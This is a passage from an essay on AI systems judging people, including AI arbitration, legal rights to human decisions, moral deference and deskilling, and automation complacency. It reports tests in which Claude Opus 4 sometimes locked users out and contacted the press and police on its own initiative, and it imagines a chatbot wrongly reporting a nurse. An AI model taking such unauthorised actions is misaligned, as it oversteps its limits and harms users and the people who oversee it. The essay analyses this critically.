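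Susienka, a philosopher at Sacred Heart University, makes an objection that would hold even if the machine always reached the same conclusion as human experts. It relies on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect everyone is owed simply as a person. When a court sends someone to prison for life, somebody should bear the moral weight of the decision, which means endorsing it for this person while aware of what it will do to their life. Judges owe this to defendants, and doctors to their patients, because of the roles they have taken on. An official who passes on a machine's output has only reported a result, without bearing that weight. Most writing on accountability is about who is to blame when a decision goes wrong, but Susienka is concerned with decisions that go right.

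Susienka overstates part of the argument by writing that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". A doctor who chooses a drug because it helped 80 per cent of patients in a trial is using that kind of evidence, and isn't disrespecting the patient. The point about roles is more convincing. The hospital took on duties to the nurse when it employed her, and it can't fulfil a duty to consider her case if nobody considers it.

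But those duties also include getting the decision right. If a machine did spare some nurses undeserved warnings, a panel that insisted on deciding for itself out of respect for the nurses would harm the ones it wrongly warned. Human judges don't always bear much of the weight of a decision either, since a busy magistrate may get through dozens of cases in a morning. The nurse is entitled to somebody's attention, and a human signature doesn't guarantee it. Susienka limits the conclusion to at least some high-stakes cases and wants the public to decide which ones. The conclusion also allows officials to take advice from a model, because an official who works through the file before endorsing a model's recommendation has taken on the decision.

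### Principles that citizens write

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, is concerned with who chose the machine's values, whereas the objections so far concern how it handles one person. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) identifies two deficits in the legitimacy of AI systems: the systems are opaque, and they don't belong to any political community whose members argue about how to live.

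A published constitution like Anthropic's partly reduces the first deficit, because anyone can read and criticise the principles, although they don't reveal why the model judged a particular nurse as it did. Publication does little about the second, because a private company wrote the document. Abiri compares the constitution to Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts much as a supreme court might, but gets its authority from Facebook. Anthropic has acknowledged the problem of its own outsized role: "after all, we wrote the constitution ourselves". In a 2023 experiment, it asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on principles and propose new ones, though it remained free to ignore their answers. The resulting constitution emphasised objectivity and accessibility more than the company's own version did.

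Abiri's remedy is for citizens to write the constitution through public hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Every developer of a leading model would then have an obligation, or strong incentives, to train it on the constitution of the country where people use it. Abiri calls this a thought experiment because it assumes that such training works as developers claim.

The proposal would improve on principles that a company can rewrite whenever it likes. But Abiri mostly uses "legitimacy" in the sociologist's sense, to mean a widespread belief that those in power exercise it rightfully, and writes that for this purpose, whether the principles make decisions fairer matters less than whether citizens believe they do. Such a belief would explain why the nurse's colleagues put up with a machine's warnings, but it wouldn't show that the hospital had any right to issue them, because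 people can believe an authority is rightful when it isn't.

Like OpenAI's Model Spec, a constitution for a whole country would be too general to settle whether mercy or equal treatment came first that night. A more fundamental difficulty is that writing rules and applying them are separate powers. Elected legislators wrote the criminal law, but a passer-by who has read it closely still can't convict anybody. If citizens wrote a model's principles, they would have public authority, but the public would still need to decide separately whether a model may apply them to people. It might allow this for parking fines and refuse it for disciplinary hearings.

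### Consent and the AI arbitrator

Agreement is a simpler source of authority, because two parties to a contract can let almost anybody settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a leading American provider of private dispute resolution, is testing whether this can include an AI. On 3 November 2025, it opened an AI arbitrator service for two-party construction disputes that can be decided without hearing witnesses (American Arbitration Association, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) quotes the association's speaker as saying that "no one can force you to do it", and reports that the association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards.

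The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes a system whose name is misleading, because a human arbitrator decides every case. Each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities, and checks the system's summaries of them. The system then describes and analyses the main issues, and the arbitrator edits the description and comments on the analysis. Finally, the system drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises and issues. The parties see the summaries of the case and the final award, but not the analysis or the draft, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator rethought the whole case or made only minor corrections.

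The association advertises "early results" of 20 to 25 per cent less time and at least 35 per cent lower costs. But the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) notes that the service had not produced a single award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. In February, Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reported the association's figure of 30 to 45 days for a case instead of 60 to 75. That would cut the time by roughly 40 to 50 per cent, about twice the advertised reduction, and the figure can't have come from completed cases. None of these figures measure whether the awards are fair. *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (Simson, 2026) reports that many lawyers liked the idea but didn't want to be the first to use it.

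When two building companies with lawyers use the service, their consent seems to give it all the authority it needs. Both know what they are giving up, either can refuse, and disputes over invoices and delivery dates consist largely of hard decisions. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, worries about a two-tier system in which expensive disputes get full human deliberation and small ones get a machine's draft. But if a small firm would otherwise drop its claim, a machine's draft is better than nothing.

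Consent would mean much less in the nurse's case. Bloomberg Government reports that the association expects to move into employment and consumer disputes, and Quinn Emanuel explains that parties can agree before a dispute arises. A hospital could put such an agreement into every employment contract. Nobody would have to force a nurse who needed the job to sign it, and she probably wouldn't read it first. Years later, the hospital could point to her signature as consent, though she had hardly chosen her judge.

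Under a California law signed on 30 September 2026, an arbitrator "shall not delegate any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI (GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026). The law makes no exception for parties who freely agree to let a machine decide. Arbitrators must also tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) concluded from an early draft that the bill would keep the association's service out of arbitration based in California. The final wording leaves this open, because it isn't clear whether analysing the issues and drafting the award count as part of deciding or only as preparation for it.

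The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), an analysis of the bill, traces it to repeated cases in which lawyers and judges relied carelessly on faulty AI output. Better models could put an end to such cases, but the bill's ban on letting AI decide arbitrations would still apply because it makes no exception for accurate tools. A concern about reliability thus led to a rule about who may judge. That rule may not last. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that a categorical state ban risks conflict with federal law, which protects people's freedom to choose how they arbitrate. In the same article, Amy Schmitz of Ohio State University doubted that courts would enforce an award under that federal law if no human had signed off on it.

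### The law in December 2026

Europe comes closest to a general right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

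Dismissing the nurse would clearly be significant enough, but a note on her file might not be. The word "solely" also leaves a loophole, since a hospital could have a manager click "approve" on every recommendation. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score was an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. The same reasoning might apply to a hospital that nearly always followed its model.

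Article 22 may soon become weaker. According to Mondaq's summary, the European Commission proposed changes in November 2025 to the rules on solely automated decisions, including decisions needed for a contract. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that loosening the test of necessity would damage one of the regulation's strongest safeguards. Member states' governments agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the other EU institutions come next. The existing article applies until those negotiations produce a new law.

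The EU's AI Act classes as high-risk any AI system that helps a court to research and interpret the facts and the law or apply the law to a case, as well as systems that employers use to evaluate their staff. Providers and users of these systems will have duties that include human oversight. The Act's preamble adds that a human must make the final decision, but a preamble only guides how courts read the binding articles, none of which bans AI judges outright. The duties, which are the Act's main protections for people whom courts or employers judge with the help of AI, were due to start on 2 August 2026. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* locates the new date in Article 113.

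Some courts have made their own rules on using AI. In July 2025, the Kerala High Court in India told the state's district judges not to use AI to reach any finding, order or judgment.

US law recognizes no general right to a human decision. The leading case is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which a defendant objected that his sentencing judge had seen his COMPAS risk score. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult such scores as long as the score doesn't determine the sentence and the judge gives other reasons for it. More recently, according to LegalTech Monitor, Judge Edith Jones, quoting a senator, wrote for a federal appeals court that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" and that the public must not perceive judges as outsourcing theirs. The concern about perception is about legitimacy, since a judge who secretly used a model would damage public confidence if people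 found out, even if the judge had used it flawlessly.

American courts haven't yet ruled on a decision that a machine actually made. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a man who had lost an arbitration accused the arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide it. A federal court dismissed his petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, partly because less than $75,000 was at stake, according to Bloomberg Government. Anyone with a similar complaint about a small claim may struggle to get a federal court to hear it.

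### Against a general right to a human

These rules assume that a human decision is worth protecting. Huq challenges this assumption in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He examines four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need to treat them as individuals, and harm to society. He finds that none supports a general right, and instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which courts could enforce. The paper's title misleads some readers; Susienka, for example, cites Huq as a supporter of the right to a human decision.

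If a program's predictions are calibrated, about 20 of every 100 defendants it gives a 20 per cent risk of missing court will miss it, and an auditor can check this by counting. A right to calibrated predictions would help most defendants more than a right to see an overworked judge, because someone jailed over a bad forecast needs a more accurate one.

It would do much less for the nurse, because there is no outcome against which an auditor could check a verdict that she was 70 per cent blameworthy. This fits Huq's own exception for decisions with "normative shades". His argument defeats a general right to a human decision, which would cover even hard decisions that machines make better, but it leaves room for a narrower right where the standard is imprecise and the consequences are serious.

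Even the narrower right might be best if people could waive it. Some would prefer the machine, such as a nurse who knows that everyone on the panel is a friend of the manager. If she could waive her right to a hearing, she could choose between the panel and the machine, which the hospital's usual procedure doesn't allow.

### When a chatbot judges its user

Chatbots act on judgements about the people who use them, usually without giving them a hearing. Refusing to help is the mildest response and needs little authority. A neighbour may refuse to lend a ladder to somebody he thinks is a burglar without having to prove it. But refusal works as a penalty when people have nowhere else to go. For example, a hospital might handle all shift swaps through a chatbot, which could then refuse to deal with a nurse because of how she had spoken to it.

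Ending a conversation goes further. In August 2025, Anthropic let two Claude models do this in rare cases of persistent abuse, after attempts to redirect the user had failed. The company presented the feature mainly as a precaution in case models have welfare, and the user could start a new conversation immediately, so it resembles hanging up on an abusive caller more than punishing one. Closing an account is more serious, and companies rely on their terms of service for the right to do it. Users agreed to those terms, but only in the sense that the nurse would have agreed to her arbitration clause.

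Reporting somebody to the authorities can have grave consequences, and legislators have plainly authorised it only in some cases. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they become aware of, and investigators then decide what to do. In other cases the company sets the threshold. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it sends conversations to human reviewers when its systems detect a user planning to harm others, and that it may inform the police if the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. At the time, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It helps that a human makes the final decision, but a private company has chosen which dangers justify disclosing a user's conversations.

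A model could also report somebody on its own initiative. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it placed the model in invented scenarios with evidence of serious wrongdoing, gave it access to tools such as email and told it to act boldly. The model sometimes locked users out of systems or wrote to the press and law enforcement. In its constitution of January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to rule out such unauthorised reporting, at least for now, partly because Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough and mistakes could do great harm, and partly because society hasn't set up any support for AI systems that report people. Better training could make Claude's judgement good enough, but people outside the company would still have to agree who should receive such reports and what they may do with them.

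Suppose a nurse at home tells a chatbot that she gave a dying man morphine for his pain an hour before his daughter arrived. This is ordinary care, but a model with only her account might flag it as a possible killing. If it reported her to the police, she could face an investigation based on a report from a system that nobody had asked to watch her. A colleague who suspected a killing would report it through the hospital, which has a procedure for such concerns and would check the drug chart first.

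## What human deliberation contributes beyond the verdict

Suppose the hospital's staff vote to let a model decide disciplinary cases, which settles the dispute about its authority, and its verdicts are as good as the old panel's. The panel's members no longer spend an afternoon arguing about a case like the nurse's. Whether the hospital has lost anything depends on what those arguments gave people besides a verdict.

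### Knowing why the verdict is right

If a friend says that eating meat is wrong but gives no reasons, many people would find it odd to simply believe her, though they would happily take her word on whether animals can suffer. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls such a statement pure moral testimony, and asks why trusting it seems odd when the friend may well be right. One explanation is that moral experts are hard to identify. Hills doubts that this is enough, because people have similar grounds for doubting their own moral judgement and still feel they should work the question out for themselves.

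Her own answer is that trusting the friend can give someone knowledge that a claim is true without an understanding of why. She defines this understanding as a set of abilities. If the right verdict is that the hospital shouldn't warn the nurse, a panel member who understands why can usually:

1. follow somebody else's explanation of the verdict
2. explain it in their own words
3. reach the verdict when given only the reasons
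4. reach the right verdict when the facts are slightly different, for instance when a nurse lets in the brother of a patient who is terrified of an operation the next morning
5. supply the reasons when given only the verdict
6. supply the right reasons in the slightly different case

Reading a model's letter exercises only the first of these. The rest take practice, so someone who has read many good verdicts may still not know what to do about the brother.

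Hills also thinks understanding matters for how people act. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him to does the right thing, but not for the reason that makes it right. The same is true of a panel that spares the nurse only because the model recommended it.

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, replies that trusting other people's moral judgement is no worse than trusting them about anything else. She thinks the usual examples mislead. In one, Sam sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his expensive suit to save her. This is disturbing because Sam doesn't know the answer, and it would be no less disturbing if he had worked it out alone. Sliwa prefers ordinary cases, such as a couple who ask a friend whether it would be fair to expect the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding. The friend has nothing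 to gain, so her judgement is probably better than theirs. A doctor who is short of sleep or treating a friend asks a colleague to read an X-ray for the same kind of reason.

Hills accepts much of this. She discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it, and agrees that people with such flawed judgement may do better to take someone else's word. She claims that deferring is usually less than ideal, but not always wrong. So a panel chair who is close friends with the nurse would have a good reason to defer on either view.

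But Sliwa's examples involve people who ask for help now and then. The tired doctor still reads most of her own X-rays, whereas the hospital has handed over every case. A policy of deference could do harm even if a single act of deference does not.

A model that gives reasons also offers more than pure testimony, and Hills does not object to advice that people assess critically. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than deferential. A long exchange in which a panel member objects and the model answers might count as cooperative. The exchange would be less useful if the model gave in to every objection, because the member would never find out whether the objections were any good.

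The harder problem for anyone who uses Hills to defend human panels is that the panel gains understanding from a decision that leaves the nurse with a warning. If the model judged better than the panel, a hospital that kept the panel would be giving nurses undeserved warnings for the sake of its managers' moral education. That understanding could still benefit nurses if it helped the panel with later cases, but the model would decide those too.

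The model wouldn't decide whether to open the ward door. The nurse had to decide that night, with only a few minutes and nobody to ask, and most moral decisions in a hospital are made like that, long before anyone writes them up. Staff who have sat on panels, or argued with people who have, learn the reasons for the visiting rule and can use them on the ward. When the frightened patient's brother turns up, those reasons help more than knowing which acts led to warnings, which is all that staff learn from verdicts alone.

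### Whether moral judgement fades without practice

Aristotle called the ability to judge well in particular situations *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, and thought that people acquire it by exercising it. Vallor's *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014) applies this idea to technologies such as automated weapons and social robots. Green's *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling* extends it to decisions that people delegate to AI, and defines moral deskilling as the loss of skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. Vallor thought this loss was avoidable and that the same technologies could also make people more skilled, though she saw no sign that markets or culture were pushing in that direction.

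*Against Moral Deference* (Yang 2026) describes a version of this worry, from the philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman, that would remain even if developers eliminated bias and AI decided more fairly than people do. They argue that people become wise by using their judgement, and that using it well is part of what makes a human life go well. When software takes over hiring or lending decisions, the people who used to make them have fewer chances to use their judgement. Evidence can test the prediction that this skill will decline, but not the claim that exercising it is valuable in itself.

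The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes a 2025 Polish study of 19 doctors and 1,443 examinations. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations. After AI had become routine, the rate in examinations they did without it was 22.4 per cent. The study only compared the periods before and after, so the fall could have had other causes, such as healthier patients or busier doctors in the later period.

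A newer study found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
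|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, these doctors did about as well after AI as before it. The experienced doctors' detection rate hardly changed. The results make a fall as steep as the Polish one unlikely in either group, but a smaller fall is possible. The evidence is weaker for the less experienced doctors, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and because doctors who are still learning might improve enough to hide a loss of skill.

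Deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore an open question, and its relevance to moral judgement is more doubtful. Sliwa offers some support for the comparison, suggesting that learning to recognise unfairness may be a lot like learning to read X-rays, because people have to see many cases before they can tell the tricky ones apart. She uses this to defend asking for advice, but it also supports Vallor's argument, since a skill that takes practice to acquire may take practice to keep. Sliwa adds that a trainee who consults a supervisor can become better at reading X-rays. The Norwegian doctors used the AI for months and showed no measurable lasting benefit, though it only marked polyps and never explained anything.

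Other differences weaken the comparison. Even within medicine, Sánchez finds that results from perceptual tasks don't carry over to open-ended reasoning. AI improved detection in several trials, but in the review's only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and doctors without it scored 74 per cent. That difference could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92 per cent. If the benefits of AI don't transfer between tasks, the harms may not either. Doctors also practise colonoscopy only at work, while panel members judge their children, friends and colleagues every day. They would hardly get out of practice by losing a few hearings a year, but they might if they also took every family quarrel to a chatbot.

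Researchers also couldn't track a decline in moral judgement the way they track polyp detection, because no laboratory test can show how much blame a nurse deserved. The colonoscopy studies are a reason for hospitals to watch for moral deskilling, but they are very weak evidence that it is happening.

Yang argues that even a far more advanced machine, one that chose its own ethical standards, need not erode practical wisdom. The machine would have no feelings and so could not bear responsibility for its decisions. People would remain responsible, which gives them a reason to keep thinking. Yang expects them to become wiser in two ways. The machine could do routine work, such as compiling medical records for a committee that allocates organs, which would give the committee more time to discuss how to weigh the length of a patient's life against its quality. And whenever the machine's decision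 differed from the committee's, the members would have to work out which was right.

This is a reasonable account of good advice, but it depends on people acting on the incentive. Yang concedes that they may accept recommendations out of convenience, and expects the high stakes of moral decisions to keep them alert. In the hospital, the stakes are high for the nurse but fairly low for the manager who signs the letter. Yang also grants that routine work may build judgement. For example, a panel member who phones the family that a colleague turned away the week before may learn more about the harm the visiting rule does than one who reads a summary.

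### Arguing about doubt

In the film *Mercy* (2026), an AI judge gives a police officer 90 minutes to bring his "guilt score" down from 97.5 to 92 per cent, or die for his wife's murder. In *AI is showing up in court cases*, Chakravarti, who studies juries at Wesleyan University, uses the film to argue that jurors have to consider what kind of doubt they have, which a score leaves out, as well as how much. Suppose two jurors are each 95 per cent sure of a defendant's guilt. One can't see how the defendant reached the house in time, and the other distrusts the only witness. Studying a map may settle the first doubt, while the second may be a reason to acquit. Judges give jurors only a brief explanation of "reasonable doubt", so each jury has to decide what that standard requires.

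A model could describe both doubts, probably very well, but it couldn't share the burden of convicting somebody, which Chakravarti considers part of the jury's purpose. Chakravarti draws on the legal scholar James Whitman, who traces the idea of reasonable doubt to medieval Christians' fear of passing a judgement that belonged to God. Whitman suggests that when a verdict must be unanimous, the jurors can take "moral comfort" in spreading the responsibility among twelve people.

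That comfort helps the jurors more than the defendant. Members of a firing squad also share responsibility, and sharing it makes it easier for each of them to shoot. Unanimity is easier to defend because every juror has to be convinced, so somebody has to give reasons to people who may object. On the nurse's panel, a member who thinks junior nurses need a lesson now and then would have to say so in front of a colleague who used to be one, and he might reconsider. If the model decides, nobody has to state such a reason aloud.

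Chakravarti's evidence is historical, and measurements of actual juries are less favorable to deliberation. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found that the side with a majority on the first vote won in about nine juries out of ten. Discussion may still change how jurors understand a case or feel about the result, but it seldom overturns the first majority.

A judge sitting alone can also deliberate. Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026) presents the abstract of an article by Nathalie Smuha, who bases her ideal of a judge on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's idea of "poetic justice". Besides knowing the law, this judge recognises the individuality and dignity of the people in court, uses emotion to understand the case more fully, and has imagination. Smuha regards these as human virtues but doesn't conclude that judges should avoid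 AI. She argues that older systems seem to work against her ideal, while generative AI could strengthen or weaken a judge's virtues depending on its design and use.

For example, a panel member who has heard only from the nurse could ask a model to describe that week from the point of view of the family her colleague turned away. This might widen his sympathies. It might also save him the effort of imagining anything, and leave him sympathising with details that the model made up. Either way, he is still the judge. If the model replaced him, his virtues would no longer play a part in the hearing, and the nurse could reasonably ask whether they had ever benefited her in a way that an equally good verdict wouldn't.

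### Three judges, or one judge three times

Having several judges also helps in a way that requires no virtue at all. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that a majority can be more reliable than any of its members. Suppose three panel members must decide whether the nurse knew the visiting policy. Each is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent:

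- All three are right: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512
- Exactly two are right: 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384
- The majority is right: 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their errors independently, their majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If the judges are three copies of one model that always agree, their majority is still right only 80 per cent of the time. Copies whose answers vary by chance gain a little from voting, but all three share any mistaken assumption the model picked up in training.

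Human panels don't get the full benefit either. If the other members follow the chair in half the cases and judge independently in the rest, the majority is right 84.8 per cent of the time. Discussion can therefore reduce the benefit of having a panel, because people who persuade each other also pass on their mistakes. Members can keep some of that benefit by writing down their own view before anyone speaks. If each member is right only 40 per cent of the time, perhaps because they share a prejudice about junior nurses, the majority is right even less often, 35.2 per cent of the time.

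Independence matters most on appeal. Suppose 100 nurses appeal warnings they don't deserve. A new panel that is right 80 per cent of the time, and doesn't share the first judge's errors, would clear about 80 of them. It would also clear about 20 of every 100 nurses who deserved their warnings. If the hospital instead ran the same files through the same model again, it would clear almost nobody. The model could correct its verdict if the appeal added a missing fact, such as the nurse's two calls for help. But if it had learned to be harsh on junior nurses, it would judge her appeal just as harshly, and so would every other hospital's copy.

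Yang calculates how errors accumulate over the series of judgements that a difficult case involves. A machine that is right 95 per cent of the time on each judgement has only a 77 per cent chance of getting five in a row right, and less than 60 per cent for ten. Yang concludes that a machine would need to be right about 99.99 per cent of the time before people could trust it to decide alone. That standard is too strict, because the calculation assumes that every mistake ruins the verdict and that no later step can correct an earlier one. Human panels would also fail it, but they can still work because one member sometimes notices what another has missed, which is more likely if the two think differently.

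Condorcet's result assumes that there is a right answer. There is one to whether the nurse knew the policy, but there may not be one to whether mercy should have come before equal treatment. On questions like the second, independent judges are useful because they can disagree openly, and their disagreement can change the standard. For centuries, a husband in England could not be guilty of raping his wife. Around 1990, some lower-court judges began refusing to apply this exemption, while others still applied it. In 1991 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that it was no longer part of the law.

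A system trained on the earlier judgments would probably have applied the exemption in every courtroom, leaving the higher court no disagreement to resolve. Parliament could still have changed the law, and a developer could have retrained the system, though retraining would have let a company decide the matter without a hearing. Some of the variation that critics of human judges call noise is therefore how bad standards get challenged. Much of it does not help in this way, such as when a judge is stricter on Fridays. And while the English courts disagreed, a woman's protection could depend on which judge heard her case.

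The same thing can happen on a small scale at the hospital. If one panel warns a nurse for opening the door and another doesn't, somebody will complain that this is unfair, and the managers may write an exception for dying patients. If every panel gave the warning, people might still complain, but they couldn't point to a panel that had decided otherwise on the same facts.

### Deliberation as it happens

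The discussion so far compares the machine with people who read the file, listen and argue, but many of those who face judgement never get that. According to the Pew Research Center, only about 2 per cent of defendants in US federal criminal cases went to trial in 2018, and most of the rest pleaded guilty, so no jury deliberated on their cases. In a busy hospital, the ward manager might deal with the nurse alone, in ten minutes between meetings, using a standard letter. If a model took over that job, there would be no shared responsibility or independent judges to lose, and probably little understanding, since the manager was only filling in a template. A manager who asked the model for the best case against a warning might even deliberate for the first time.

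Discussion does not always make people fairer. In *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman compared the views of more than 3,000 people before and after they deliberated in mock juries. Juries typically awarded more money than their median member had favoured beforehand, and discussion made the awards less predictable. When juries rated how severely to punish someone, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones. A panel already inclined to punish the nurse severely could therefore become more severe after discussion.

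Some panels are cruel and use hearings to humiliate people. The argument from practice gives no reason to preserve these panels. Aristotle pointed out that people become bad builders by building badly, and that they become unjust in the same way, through how they deal with others. On this account, managers who spend years bullying junior staff in hearings become more unjust by doing so.

The hospital therefore needs to know how its hearings work before it can tell what would be lost by replacing them with a machine. It could find out how long they last, whether members ever change their minds, and whether the nurse gets to speak before the members have decided. If it looks only at costs, it will probably replace the wrong hearings first, because four people arguing for an afternoon cost far more than one manager with a standard letter.

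## How advice turns into replacement, and what might prevent it

A hospital can also lose its hearings without ever deciding to replace them. It might buy a model only to save the panel some paperwork and find, a few years later, that the model in effect decides who gets a warning. The change could happen in five steps:

1. Cases arrive faster than the panel can hear them.
2. The model drafts a recommendation and a letter for each case.
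3. The draft becomes the default, so only a member who disagrees with it has any work to do.
4. Members approve drafts without going through the files.
5. Eventually nobody at the hospital has judged enough cases to recognise a bad draft.

Most of the evidence for these steps comes from courts, and it is much stronger for some than for others.

### From backlog to signature

US federal courts already have a backlog. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* attributes this to a shortage of judges, and adds that invented citations in AI-written filings are increasing judges' work. More people are also suing without a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that their share of non-prisoner federal civil cases rose from a long-run average of 11 per cent to 16.8 per cent in the 2025 financial year. *The New Pro Se*,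 a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings, finds almost the same rise.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy can't prove AI caused it. Evidence from state courts is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026), signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third of the complaints examined in Santa Clara County, California, in 2026. But a detector flagged between 10 and 98 per cent of the same complaints depending on its settings, and people who drafted a complaint with AI might have sued without it.

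Few American judges report having reached the second step. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 replies:

| Use of AI in judicial work | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Any of the listed tools, however rarely | 61.6% |
| Any of the listed tools, weekly or daily | 22.4% |
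| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The last two figures represent two judges each. They are probably too low, since a judge who lets a chatbot decide cases has good reason not to answer a survey about it. Some judges also didn't know what their staff were doing. Only 20.4 per cent formally banned AI in their chambers, and 24.1 per cent had no official policy. Fifteen judges who said they don't use AI in their work had named at least one AI tool they do use, including three who use one every week. They may have thought such occasional help too minor to mention, and a habit can grow unnoticed that way.

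Once a draft exists, it affects the decision even if the judge is free to ignore it. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman warn in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that seeing any single answer, even a random one, can anchor a person's thinking. They cite an experiment in which an arbitrary figure influenced sentencing at least as much as precedent did. The experiment detected no effect of precedent, which makes the comparison less impressive, but the arbitrary figure should have had no effect either. Unlike a bare number, a draft letter also makes accepting less work than rejecting, because a panel member who accepts it only has to sign it, while one who rejects it has to write her own and probably explain herself to a colleague.

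Still, people don't always come to rely more on a machine's advice. Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that made judges consult a risk score when setting bail. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Megan Stevenson, 2018) found that the judges changed their practice at first, then gradually returned to their old habits. A score may be easier to ignore than a draft order, since the judge still has to make the order.

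There is better evidence that people approve AI drafts without reviewing them. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi released opinions containing false information, which both traced to staff who had used AI. Each draft went out before the judge's chambers had finished its usual checks. These were accidents, but they show that a judge's name on an opinion doesn't guarantee that the judge has checked it.

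Psychologists have studied the same problem in pilots and other operators for decades. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this work in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that people miss a machine's failures mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. A backlog therefore makes the fourth step more likely. Both beginners and experts were susceptible, and training and instructions did not prevent people from relying too much on automated advice.

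People may also stop checking a model's judgements because catching each mistake takes so long. Suppose that reviewing a file properly takes 20 minutes and that a careful reader notices half of the model's mistakes. If the model is wrong in 5 cases out of 100, the reader catches about one mistake every 13 hours. If a better model is wrong in only 1 case out of 100, catching a mistake takes about 67 hours. A sensible manager with a full ward might well stop reading the files. Most doubts about a machine's reliability shrink as models improve, but the risk that people stop checking grows, and an undeserved warning does a nurse just as much harm when such warnings are rarer.

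The last step has the least evidence behind it. Some judges in Jaitley and colleagues' survey worried about losing their skills, but it is unclear whether moral judgement fades without practice. Even if no individual loses the ability to review, an organisation can. Experienced panel members retire, and their successors may have seen hundreds of the model's letters without ever arguing over a case from the beginning. By then the hospital could not easily go back to hearings.

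### Advice that moves people

A panel member who does read the whole file may still follow the model, because its advice affects how she sees the case. Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl tested this in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023). They asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed each of 767 Americans one of these answers and asked them to judge a dilemma of this kind.

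People's judgements moved towards whichever answer they had read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. Yet 80 per cent said they would have judged the same way without the advice. The chatbot's inconsistency did not protect them, because each person saw only one answer and could not know that someone else had received the opposite one.

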